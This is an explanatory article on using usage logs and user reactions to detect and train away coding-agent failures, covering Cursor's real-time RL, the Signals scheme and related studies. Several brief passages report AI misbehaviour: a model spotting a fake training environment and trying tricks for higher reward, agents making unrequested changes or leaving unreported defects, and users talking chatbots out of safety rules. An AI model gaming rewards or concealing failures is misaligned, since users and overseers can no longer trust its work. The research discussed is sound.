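# What user behavior in usage logs reveals about AI agent failures

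## What usage logs record and what counts as an agent failure

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, so it can act on files, websites or databases as well as write replies. A chatbot asked to fix a bug suggests code, while a coding agent opens the project's files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) describes the loop behind products such as GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex: the model reasons about the task and picks an action, a program carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete.

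Companies that run agents keep usage logs, which are time-stamped records of what the agent did and how its user responded. The basic unit is the session, one continuous stretch of work between a user and an agent, from the first request to the last recorded event. A session consists of turns, each made up of one user message and everything the agent does before it stops.

A single turn can include many agent actions. Liu and colleagues analyzed 13.5 million Copilot sessions from one week of June 2026. The median session had 3 turns and lasted 4.2 minutes, though a few very long sessions pulled the average above an hour. Users directly triggered about 13% of the calls to the model, and the agent's own loop triggered the rest. In the busiest tenth of turns, the agent used tools at least 21 times. If a user is annoyed at the end of such a turn, any of those actions could be the reason, and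 the log does not show which.

### What the log holds

Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, the documentation for the company's coding agent Claude Code, lists the events that an organization can export. The logs record the time and length of every user message. For every completed tool call, meaning one action such as reading a file or running a command, they record the tool's name, how long the call took and whether it succeeded. Counters track lines of code added and removed, as well as commits, which are saved versions of a project. A shared identifier links each message to the events it triggered, so an analyst can reconstruct the turn. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes much the same record for Cowork, the company's desktop agent, so such data is also available for work other than programming.

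Permission entries don't always record a human decision. Agents often have to show an approval prompt, which asks the user for permission to carry out one action. Claude Code's log has separate codes for a user who chose "No", dismissed the prompt without answering, approved once, or approved permanently, and for a decision that the settings made without asking anyone. An analyst who counts every acceptance as a human judgment will include many that the settings made. Before version 2.1.216, the log could also record a permission request that failed for technical reasons as a user's refusal.

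The logs also leave out a lot. By default, Claude Code strips message text from the exported log and omits any command the user refused. The Copilot data contained no message text or code. Logs without message text can show that a user stopped the agent and then sent a 40-character message, but not what was in it.

Chat records also don't show what users do outside the agent's window. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the chat records of 20,574 coding sessions, so they had to leave out cases where a programmer rejected the agent's work without saying so or fixed the code by hand. What later happened to the code is recorded in the project's version history, which an analyst has to match to the session.

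### Why ratings are not enough

An explicit report is a rating, complaint or bug report that a user deliberately submits, and hardly anyone submits one. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 programmers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks in spring 2025. Every reply had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the programmers pressed one on only about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), which gave a rating to about 2% of conversations. The paper attributes this to motivation, since programmers have to interrupt their own work to rate a reply. The few users who rate replies may also not be representative of the rest.

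Ratings are still good evidence of what can go wrong, though not of how often it does. *Wink* (2026) describes a coding editor with Like and Dislike buttons. Its makers read through the disliked sessions and listed the types of failure they found, including ignored instructions, unrequested changes and endless loops.

So the makers of agents turn to implicit signals, events that the user produced for another purpose and that someone else reads as evidence of success or failure. For agents the main ones are these:

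- **Interruption:** the user stops the agent while it is still working.
- **Refused action:** the user says no to an approval prompt.
- **Deleted or rewritten code:** the user throws out the agent's work before committing it, or removes it from the project later.
- **Pushback:** after the agent has finished a turn, the user sends a message that corrects it, rejects its work or reports that something is broken. Many repeated requests and angry messages belong here.
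- **Abandonment or a request for a human:** the user walks away from an unfinished session, or asks to deal with a person.

Most of these reactions have a favorable counterpart, such as an approval, code that stays in the project or a word of thanks. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) adds tool calls that fail or repeat in a loop, and external problems such as outages and usage limits, all of which leave traces even when the user doesn't react.

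### The precedent in web search

Chen and colleagues trace the idea back to web search, where engineers also had few ratings but plenty of data on behavior, such as clicks, time spent on a page and reworded queries. *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, a 2005 study by Fox and colleagues, tested whether behavior could substitute for ratings. The researchers built a browser that recorded what people did in an ordinary workplace and asked them to rate individual pages and whole searches. Behavior correlated with the ratings, and the best predictions for a single page combined clicks, time and how the person left the page or ended the search.

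Single measures were less reliable. In some studies, people spent longer reading news stories that interested them, but in a study of search, reading time varied so much between people and tasks that it did not indicate whether a document was relevant.

In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) studied why clicks mislead by tracking students' eye movements while the students answered ten questions with Google. For some students, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results or reversed the whole list. Students clicked more on links near the top even when they had looked at more relevant ones, which the researchers called a trust bias. Clicks also depended on how good the other results on the page were. The researchers concluded that clicks were "informative but biased" because they don't reliably show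 whether a particular page is relevant, but are reasonably accurate on average for comparing pages.

That repair is hard to apply to agents because the user usually sees one piece of work and no alternatives to it. The trust bias still applies, since a user may accept an edit only because they trust the agent. Despite such biases in search data, Agichtein (2006) and others were already proposing to use searchers' actions to improve rankings.

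### Three standards of failure

An agent user's goal is harder to define than that of a searcher, who wants a relevant page. People who write about agent failures use "failure" to mean at least three different things.

The narrowest standard for failure is whether the agent did what the user asked. Tang and colleagues distinguish a programmer's instructions (what they explicitly ask for) from their intentions (what they actually want). In one of their cases, anyone who reads the request can see that the agent violated it. The programmer asked for a minimal database change to let one column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow.

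Failures to follow a user's intent are less clear-cut. Another programmer asked for pagination, wanting separate pages to click through, and the agent built a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls. The agent's reading was plausible. Tang and colleagues found that in 44% of the cases where an agent misread the intent, the programmer had left something important out of the request. Who is at fault in such cases is debatable, but the user still did not get what they wanted.

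The gap between the two standards can be wide. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared them on a well-known coding benchmark that uses automated tests to decide whether an agent has solved a real software problem. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had a single attempt with no feedback, so newer ones used normally may do better. The maintainers' judgments were also imperfect, since they approved only 68% of the 47 human-written changes METR mixed in, all of which the projects had accepted. The gap remained after METR adjusted for that noise.

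Some of the rejected changes solved the problem but broke other code in the project. These are failures by the third standard, which covers defects or damage discovered later, perhaps long after the user has closed the session. Users cannot react to a defect they have not found, and the agent's closing message is a weak substitute for their reaction. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests agents that keep building on their own code, analyzes 2,157 final reports. Claude Opus 5.5 reported gaps in 68% of the steps it had failed, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%. No other model did so in more than 37%.

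An agent fails when it does not do what the user asked or wanted, or does damage along the way, whether or not anyone notices. Failure is different from user dissatisfaction. Nam and colleagues point out that a user can be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or satisfied with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. Personality and stress also affect what people type, so a programmer may swear at an agent that has met all three standards.

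### One session, two readings

In an invented example, a programmer at an online shop writes to a coding agent, "Customers who double-click Pay get charged twice. Fix it." The log and the project's version history then contain five relevant events.

| Event | Reading as failure | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests permission to reset the test database. The programmer chooses "No". | The agent was about to wipe data that had nothing to do with the request. | The reset made sense, but a colleague was using the database that morning. |
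| The agent is editing files when the programmer stops it. | It had started to rewrite the invoice code, which works. | The programmer remembered a rule of the payment provider and wanted to add it. |
| The agent finishes a check on the server that blocks second charges. The programmer writes: "No, just disable the button after the first click." | The agent built something bigger than the programmer wanted. | The request left open where the fix belonged, and the programmer formed a preference only on seeing one. |
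| The agent disables the button. The programmer accepts the edit and commits it. | The programmer barely looked. A customer who reloads the page can still pay twice. | The programmer read the edit and tried it, and it works. |
| A week later the programmer reverts the commit. | Customers kept complaining about double charges. | The shop has a new checkout page and no longer needs the old button. |

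The log entries are identical under both readings. If the accepted edit left the defect in place, the server check that the programmer rejected was the better fix, and anyone who scores the session by its signals marks the agent down for its good work and up for its bad work. In that case, the agent succeeded by the stated request, since it disabled the button as told, and by the programmer's satisfaction, but failed by the defect it left behind.

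Some events are less ambiguous. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a user asked the agent to update a README file, the page that introduces a project, and the agent began to run installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The repeated request shows that the agent was not doing what the user had asked, provided that the log includes the message's text.

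### The SWE-chat dataset

SWE-chat does include the text of its sessions, which is one reason so much research on coding agents draws on it. Baumann and colleagues, at Stanford, collect sessions from open-source programmers who have installed a logging tool from Entire.io and agreed to publish the results. The tool saves each session's transcript next to the project's code and links it to the resulting commits, so outsiders can trace a request to the lines the user kept. The September 2026 version holds almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts, from 589 users and 707 code repositories. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code.

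The dataset covers an atypical group of users, early adopters of a new tool who don't mind strangers reading their sessions. None of their work is on private company code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. For studying failure, the most important omission is sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's output entirely, because the dataset includes only sessions that led to a commit. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflates their success rates.

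The labels are another source of error. An LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human reader, labeled each message as pushback or not. On 100 messages that two people had also labeled, its labels matched theirs 79 times. The links to code are also incomplete, since only 47.7% of sessions match cleanly to specific committed lines. Other work does not always provide an independent check. For example, 5,785 of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied came from SWE-chat.

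Its figures also change between versions. The April 2026 version had about 6,000 sessions, 85% of them with Claude Code, from 205 repositories. In that version, 44.3% of all agent-written code ended up in a commit, and by September the figure was 59.4%. Better agents might explain the rise, but so might the change in the mix of agents and projects over the same months. Papers from the spring, including the one by Tang and colleagues, cite the April figure.

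## The view that user behavior measures quality well enough to train on

Some developers trust implicit signals enough to train models on them with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. These developers hold that the reward can come from what users do after the agent acts.

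The best-documented case is Composer, a coding model made by Cursor, whose code editor has a built-in agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains Composer several times a day on its users' reactions. The paper was written for Cursor's own website, so the results come from the company that sells the agent. SpaceX has since bought the company, as Cursor announced in August (Cursor, 2026), and Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

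### Real users as the standard

Coding models mostly learn in simulation. The developer builds copies of software projects, sets the model tasks in them and scores the solutions. Jackson and colleagues say this has worked very well because a computer is fairly easy to simulate. The person who directs the agent and judges its work is much harder to simulate. Researchers have built models that play the user, but wherever the simulated user differs from a real one, the agent learns the wrong behavior. Training on real sessions removes that source of error.

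Artificial tasks can be very different from real ones. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares public coding benchmarks with CursorBench, an internal benchmark whose tasks come from its own engineers' sessions with agents. The median task description is 390 characters long in CursorBench and 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks. A model trained on detailed descriptions gets little practice at interpreting terse ones. Simulation can also change how the model behaves. Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model sometimes detects that its environment is fake and tries tricks to get a better reward.

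In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a similar case against paid annotators, who compare replies to isolated questions they did not ask. Annotators' judgments reflect their own opinions, and the labeling budget limits how many a developer can collect. Users have a real need when they react to a reply, and the number of reactions grows with the product.

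These reactions take users no extra effort, since a programmer who deletes a bad edit would have deleted it anyway. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, argues that developers who largely ignore the reward signals they already receive forgo performance gains indefinitely.

Behavior also covers more people than ratings do. Cursor's staff worry that thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons favor the kind of user who clicks them, according to ZenML's summary of a staff discussion. Jin and colleagues used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, users retried an earlier request and gave some feedback. Another 4.8% repeated the request without adding anything, and 1.25% expressed praise. The 26.5% includes users who merely refined their own prompt, so it isn't a failure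 rate, but these messages offer far more material than the Google programmers' ratings did.

It is less clear how much better real users are than simulated ones. *UserRL* (2025) trained agents with language models in the role of the user, and in some evaluations the agents also did well with real people. Jackson and colleagues don't compare their method with the one in *UserRL*.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

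Jackson and colleagues call their method real-time reinforcement learning. One cycle goes as follows:

1. Cursor releases a version of the model, known as a checkpoint, and the editor records how users respond to it.
2. Cursor's data systems turn those responses into rewards. A cycle draws on billions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that well-received behavior becomes more likely.
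4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, to look for significant regressions, meaning things the model now does worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor has not published the reward formula. Cassano described the signals only as signs that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output. In the discussion that ZenML summarizes, staff mention accepted edits, accepted code that stays in place, switches to another model, and cancellations.

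A public imitation shows how crudely behavior can be converted into reward. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a version for code completion, in which the model suggests the next few lines and the programmer presses Tab to accept them. Any other edit counts as a rejection. So do ten seconds without Tab, even if the programmer only stopped to answer the phone.

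Cursor's regression tests guard against some of these errors. Besides CursorBench, they include suites that test how a model handles ambiguous requests, instructions and interruptions, whether it writes good code, and whether it refrains from editing when the user only asked a question. So even Cursor does not choose which checkpoint to release based on user behavior alone. But the tests can only catch declines in what they measure, and they may all miss a new kind of bad behavior.

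### Fresh data and large batches

Jackson and colleagues want each cycle to use on-policy data, meaning users' reactions to the model being trained or to a nearly identical one. A reaction is evidence about the behavior that provoked it, and every update changes that behavior. Suppose Composer asks too few questions before editing, users respond well when it does ask, and an update makes it ask more. If Cursor kept training on the old reactions, the model would learn to ask even more questions after users had tired of them, because the data would contain no reactions to the new behavior. Jackson and colleagues give this as a reason for the short cycle, since stale data makes such overcorrection more likely.

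A short cycle can only use quick reactions. Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. In the week before the programmer in the online-shop example reverted a commit, Cursor could have replaced the model more than 30 times. Cursor could still train on that revert, but the data would no longer be on-policy.

The batches are large because of noise. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which provided infrastructure for Composer 2, explained in the Sequoia interview that in simulation a developer can give the model the same task 16 or 128 times. Training then compares each attempt with the group's average. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.75, so each success gets +0.25 and each failure −0.75. Since all the attempts are at the same task, its difficulty cancels out.

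Each real request gets only one attempt, so the effects of a hard task, a vague request or a user's bad mood average out only over a great many sessions. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy even with fresh data and that they need large batches to see any progress.

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) proposes getting around this by copying the user's workspace and having the agent redo the task there several times. One model turns the user's feedback on the original attempt into a list of criteria, and another scores the new attempts against the list without seeing the feedback. This restores the comparison within a group, but because a model now gives the scores, it also brings back some of the simulation that real users were supposed to replace.

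Cursor still trains its models in simulation first, because a failed attempt on a user's project may drive the user away, while one in simulation wastes some computing time. Cassano pointed out that people won't use a bad model, so they won't provide any reactions to learn from. Dzhulgakov called training on live users the "cherry on top", and Cassano hoped it would eventually become a larger part of training.

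### The A/B results for Composer 1.5

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares what they do. Jackson and colleagues report that the agent's edits persisted in the codebase more often (+2.28%), users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages (−3.13%), and latency, the time users wait for the model, fell by 10.3%.

All three changes are in the right direction and come from people doing their own work. Their size is hard to judge, because Jackson and colleagues give no baseline rates and don't say whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. If 10% of replies had drawn a dissatisfied message before, a relative fall of 3.13% would leave 9.7%, while a fall of 3.13 points would leave 6.9%. Under the first reading, Cursor would need roughly 140,000 replies from each version for an 80% chance of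 distinguishing the fall from luck. It may well have had that many, but the post gives neither the number of users nor a margin of error.

The drop in latency makes the other two results harder to interpret. People who wait less may complain less about the same code, so some of the improvement in mood may be due to faster responses.

A bigger gap is that none of the three figures measures whether Composer completed more tasks correctly. Persisting edits and dissatisfied messages are the same kind of evidence used in the reward, so the test shows that training on users' reactions improved those reactions. Better code would have that effect, but so would code that only looks better or fewer attempts at risky edits. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer at one point learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions. To separate these explanations, Cursor would have needed programmers to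 review finished work from both versions without knowing which version produced it.

### Learning from the next message

A reward reduces a user's reaction to a single number, which doesn't show which of the agent's actions was at fault. The user's next message often contains that information, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) presents a way to train on it directly.

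They start from the fact that a model can usually correct itself once the user has complained. So they take a logged exchange and give the same model the original request again, this time with the user's later message added as a hint. They don't ask for a new answer. They calculate how likely the model would now be to write each token of its old answer, and compare that with how likely it was without the hint:

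score of a token = log (probability with the hint ÷ probability without it)

Training then makes tokens with a positive score more likely and tokens with a negative score less likely.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model originally gave the comma after YES a probability of 0.6, and that this falls to 0.06 when the objection is added to the context. The comma's score is log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3. The probability of the word YES might rise from 0.90 to 0.95, for a score of about +0.05. Training on these scores teaches the model to stop after YES without anyone having to rate the answer or write a better one.

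Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on 14,000 real conversations. The conversations came from a subset of WildChat made up of the roughly 3% richest in complaints, corrections and similar feedback. The table shows scores before and after training. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares each model's answers with those of a reference model. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the last column covers hard math and coding problems.

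| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most of the gains are small, and the model that gained most on AlpacaEval got worse at math and coding. The scores have no margins of error, so the changes of a few tenths may be chance. But the gains do seem to come from the users' messages. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the replies in the same conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

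The result is also surprising given Cursor's insistence on fresh data, because the replies in these conversations came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not from the models being trained. Even when trained on a random sample of WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval (to 50.7) and IFEval (to 84.5), though it slipped to 13.4 on the hard problems. Jin and colleagues used feedback differently and found that they needed filtering. They had a model rewrite its reply in light of the user's message and trained it to prefer the rewrite, but first discarded any rewrite that a separate scoring model rated below the original.

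The experiments by Kleine Buening and colleagues involved chat, where there is only an answer to judge. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) applies the idea to agents and learns from whatever follows each action, whether a user's correction or a tool's output. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) found that training on shoppers' behavior improved the agent's recommendations, while training on their remarks made it better at handling objections and changes in preference. Cursor uses a similar method in a later model, but without user feedback. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the developers insert a short hint where the model went wrong, such as a list of available tools after it has called one that doesn't exist.

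Unlike a developer's hints, follow-up messages can come from anyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a well-meant correction from an attempt to steer the model toward misleading or unsafe answers.

### The assumption that users notice and react

Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it by definition produces a better model. They also think it is harder to fool real users than to game a benchmark, because users are trying to get something done. Both arguments depend on users noticing failures and then doing something the log records.

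Training on users' follow-up messages can miss flaws that users don't notice. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, a reply's score depends on how much more likely the user's next message is after that reply than after the model's replies in general. Suppose an agent writes a login page with a security hole, and the user, who hasn't seen the hole, writes "Great, now add a logout button." The user would have sent the same message after a secure page, so both pages get the same score and training doesn't favor the secure one.

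A failure that nobody notices may count in the agent's favor. Jin and colleagues found about 21 messages with feedback for every message of praise, so a developer who waited for praise would have very few successes to learn from. The developer has to treat code that stays in place as approval, whether or not the user checked it. When users change the subject, the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues usually gives the previous reply a score near zero, and sometimes a slightly positive one, though a user may also change the subject after giving up. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to leave out about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in the selected dataset because they ended after one reply and so provided no signal.

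Large batches average out the effects of users' moods and hard tasks, but not the effects of failures that users don't notice. Suppose one way of fixing bugs leaves a defect in 10 cases out of 100 and users notice all 10, while another leaves a defect in 20 out of 100 and users notice 5. A model trained on complaints will learn the second way, and more data will make it do so more reliably.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents work alone for hours, but also "crisper", because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. Crisper feedback would require users to check several hours of an agent's work well enough to find what is wrong with it.

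## The view that signals only show which sessions deserve reading

A developer who doubts that users check an agent's work so carefully can still use their reactions to decide which sessions to read. On this view, a complaint or an interruption is a reason to read the session, and the reader then works out whether the agent did anything wrong.

Chen and colleagues at the cloud company DigitalOcean write in *Signals* that their signals "are not quality scores", because whether a behavior is good depends on the context. A terse reply may be ideal for an expert and frustrating for a beginner, and a general scoring rule has to favor one of them. But nobody can read every session, and having an LLM judge read them all is expensive, so they want a nearly free way to pick out the sessions a developer is most likely to learn from.

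Mistakes also do less harm when signals are used only to choose which sessions to read. If a user swears at an agent that has done nothing wrong, a human reader loses a few minutes on the session, whereas a training loop like Cursor's could penalize good work.

### Seven signals and how to detect them

The scheme has seven signals in three groups. Interaction signals come from the conversation, execution signals from the agent's tool calls, and environment signals from the systems around the agent. The thresholds in the table come from the documentation for Plano, software that implements the scheme and passes messages between an application and its models.

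| Group | Signal | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Misalignment | The user corrects the agent, rephrases a request or asks what the agent meant. |
| Interaction | Stagnation | The agent repeats itself almost word for word, or the conversation runs well past a normal length. |
| Interaction | Disengagement | The user asks for a human, announces that they are leaving, or complains, for instance in capitals or with rows of exclamation marks. |
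| Interaction | Satisfaction | The user says thanks or confirms that something worked. |
| Execution | Failure | A tool call produces nothing usable, for example because the agent left out a required field or named a tool that doesn't exist. |
| Execution | Loop | The agent calls one tool at least three times, with the same or varying inputs, or alternates between tools for at least three cycles. |
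| Environment | Exhaustion | A service is down, a request times out, the agent hits a usage limit, or the session outgrows the amount of text the model can process. |

"Misalignment" has a narrow meaning here. It records that the user and the agent don't yet understand each other, without blaming either.

Detecting these signals doesn't require a model. For misalignment, disengagement and satisfaction, the software searches the user's messages for phrases on a list, allowing for typos. It also compares neighboring messages to catch reworded requests that contain no listed phrase. Tool calls are easier to check because their results are structured. Each flag points to the message or call that triggered it, so the reader knows where to start. The rules are crude, though. The phrase lists are mostly English and may miss indirect displeasure. Taken literally, the loop rule would flag a coding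 agent that opens three files in a row.

Whether a failure triggers an execution signal or an environment signal depends on its cause. An agent that searches a customer database too narrowly and gets an empty result triggers an execution signal, while one that sends a good query to a server that is down triggers an environment signal. Chen and colleagues use environment signals to diagnose the system but keep them out of training data, because an outage isn't evidence about the agent's decisions. A model trained on outages might learn to avoid a useful tool because the tool was once down.

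Plano follows this view less strictly, because it also turns the signals into a "quality score" from 0 to 100. The score starts at 50, rises with satisfaction and falls with the other six signals, including outages. The documentation gives an example of a session that scores 0, with six signs of disengagement, including the words "get me a human". But it also lists task completion and factual correctness among the things that signals don't capture. A developer who ranks agents by this score is again treating signals as a measure of quality.

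### A test with simulated customers

Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers of an airline or a shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records in a database. An automatic check marks a session successful only if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has given the customer all the required information.

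Three experts read 300 such sessions from a public collection: 100 drawn at random, 100 in which the customer sent at least ten messages, and 100 chosen with the help of the interaction and execution signals. They read all 300 in shuffled order, without knowing which method had picked which session. They called a session informative if it gave a developer enough concrete evidence for at least one plausible idea about how to improve the agent.

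By majority vote, 82 of the signal-picked sessions were informative, against 74 of the long ones and 54 of the random ones. The lead over random choice is far too large to be luck, but the lead over choosing by length may be due to chance (p = 0.23). The methods differed most on the shop sessions, where 78% of the signal-picked sessions were informative, against 66% of the long ones and 35% of the random ones. On the airline sessions, the share of informative sessions was between 86% and 96% for all three methods.

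The experts' verdicts are somewhat uncertain, because they agreed only moderately on which sessions were informative (0.477, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The strictest expert called 57% of the sessions informative and the most lenient 74%. When all three found a session informative, they agreed much more on its main lesson (0.829). Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that simulated customers may show less disengagement and satisfaction than real ones.

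### Informative sessions and failed sessions

The automatic check also shows how many of the 300 sessions failed, and here the ranking changes.

| Selection rule (100 sessions each) | Failed | Informative | Failed and informative | Successful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37 | 54 | 28 | 26 |
| At least ten customer messages | 70 | 74 | 59 | 15 |
| Signals | 52 | 82 | 50 | 32 |

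Counting the customer's messages turned up 70 failures, compared with 52 for the signals, and chance would produce a gap that wide only about once in a hundred tries. Counting also turned up more failures that a developer could learn from. The signals still found more useful sessions overall, because they found more than twice as many successful sessions that a developer could learn from.

Of the 82 informative sessions that the signals picked, the experts marked only two as examples of success worth copying. More often, the agent had reached the right result in a bad way, for instance by using its tools inefficiently or breaking the company's policy. A strict reader might call some of those sessions failures, since τ-bench checks little besides the final database.

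A failed session can also be uninformative. In nine of the 37 failed sessions in the random sample, the experts found nothing in the record that would help a developer understand why the agent failed.

Chen and colleagues recalculated the results as if each method had drawn the same share of failures as the random sample. After this adjustment, 77.6% of the sessions selected by signals were informative, compared with 62.7% for length and 54% for random selection. The adjustment makes sense for a developer who wants lessons of every kind, but a developer looking for failures has no reason to lower the length rule's score for finding them.

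It is unclear how well that rule would work elsewhere. An airline customer who has to send ten messages probably has a problem, but a programmer may send thirty because the work is going well.

Neither kind of selection shows how often an agent fails. Someone who read only the signal-picked sessions would put the failure rate at 52%, while the random sample suggests about 37%. The test also didn't count the failures the signals missed, and Chen and colleagues expect the signals to miss sessions where the agent is fluent but wrong.

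### What feedback adds to reading and to training

Chen and colleagues hope developers will turn the selected sessions into training examples, but they leave that to future work. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried using feedback in chat logs both to understand users and to train models, and found it more useful for understanding users.

The researchers used conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which was collected on a website where people compare chatbots. They hand-labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of these messages contained feedback, and little of it was positive. They used GPT-4o-mini to label larger samples, but only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found just 36% of the feedback identified by hand. Newer models may well do better.

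The logs did help explain why users complain. Refusals made up less than 3% of the chatbots' replies and were about as common before complaints as before other messages, so Liu and colleagues concluded that most complaints were about disappointing answers. Praise was harder to interpret. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise scored slightly above average (0.33 against 0.31) on a scale that gives higher scores to specific and demanding prompts. In LMSYS, they scored far below average (0.18 against 0.31). When the researchers read the requests, they found that many users were trying to talk the chatbot out of its safety rules and congratulated it when it gave in, which a count of thank-yous would not have shown.

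For the training experiment, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to sets of 20,000 requests and trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the results. Some requests were random, and others had received a reply that the user criticized. For the second kind, GPT-4o-mini was given either the request alone or the request and the criticism. Another approach used no new replies and pushed the model toward replies that users had praised and away from those they had criticized. The table gives the results for WildChat. GPT-4 scored the answers to MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

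| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Toward praised replies, away from criticized ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies where users had criticized the old ones | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, but written with the criticism in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

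Knowing the criticism helped on short questions but hurt on long ones. On WildBench, both models did better when trained on new replies to random requests, which involve no user feedback, and training with the criticism left Vicuna below where it had started. Liu and colleagues suggest one possible reason. If a user asks for a plot and then writes, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", the model learns to label the axis without being asked. That is a good guess when a request is vague, but WildBench requests tend to spell out what the user wants, and a model that has learned to infer unstated wishes may follow the stated ones less closely.

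*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) attributes this to the scoring instead. In its experiment, models revised 1,000 criticized replies from real conversations, with and without the user's criticism. Seeing the criticism raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. When a model fixed the problem only with the criticism, an LLM judge comparing the two revisions preferred the fixed one 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. In related tests with planted errors, judges did worse on problems that a model couldn't fix unaided. If GPT-4 had the same weakness, that might explain why criticism seemed to hurt on the harder benchmark.

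This doesn't establish that user feedback is suitable for training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model, and they relied on another LLM judge to decide which revisions had fixed the problem. On the real conversations, that judge agreed only weakly with human annotators (0.24, where 0 is chance). They also had to filter the feedback first, because much of it reflected personal preferences, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The filtering model classified only 47.9% of the criticisms as applying to everyone who might make the same request. Filtering may not be essential, since Kleine Buening and colleagues got some gains even from unfiltered conversations.

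### When noise averages out

Large batches like Cursor's can average out random errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random errors as those whose probability depends only on whether the work was right or wrong. Systematic errors depend on something else about the request or the reply, such as a particular word or format.

Suppose users accept bad work with probability *a* and reject good work with probability *b*, whatever the work looks like. If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, good work earns 1 − *b* on average and bad work earns *a*. So

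average reward of good work − average reward of bad work = 1 − *a* − *b*

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2, good work gets an average reward of 0.8 and bad work gets 0.3. The errors halve the difference, which slows learning, but with enough sessions the model will still learn that good work gets the higher reward. Bad work gets the higher reward only if *a* and *b* add up to more than 1.

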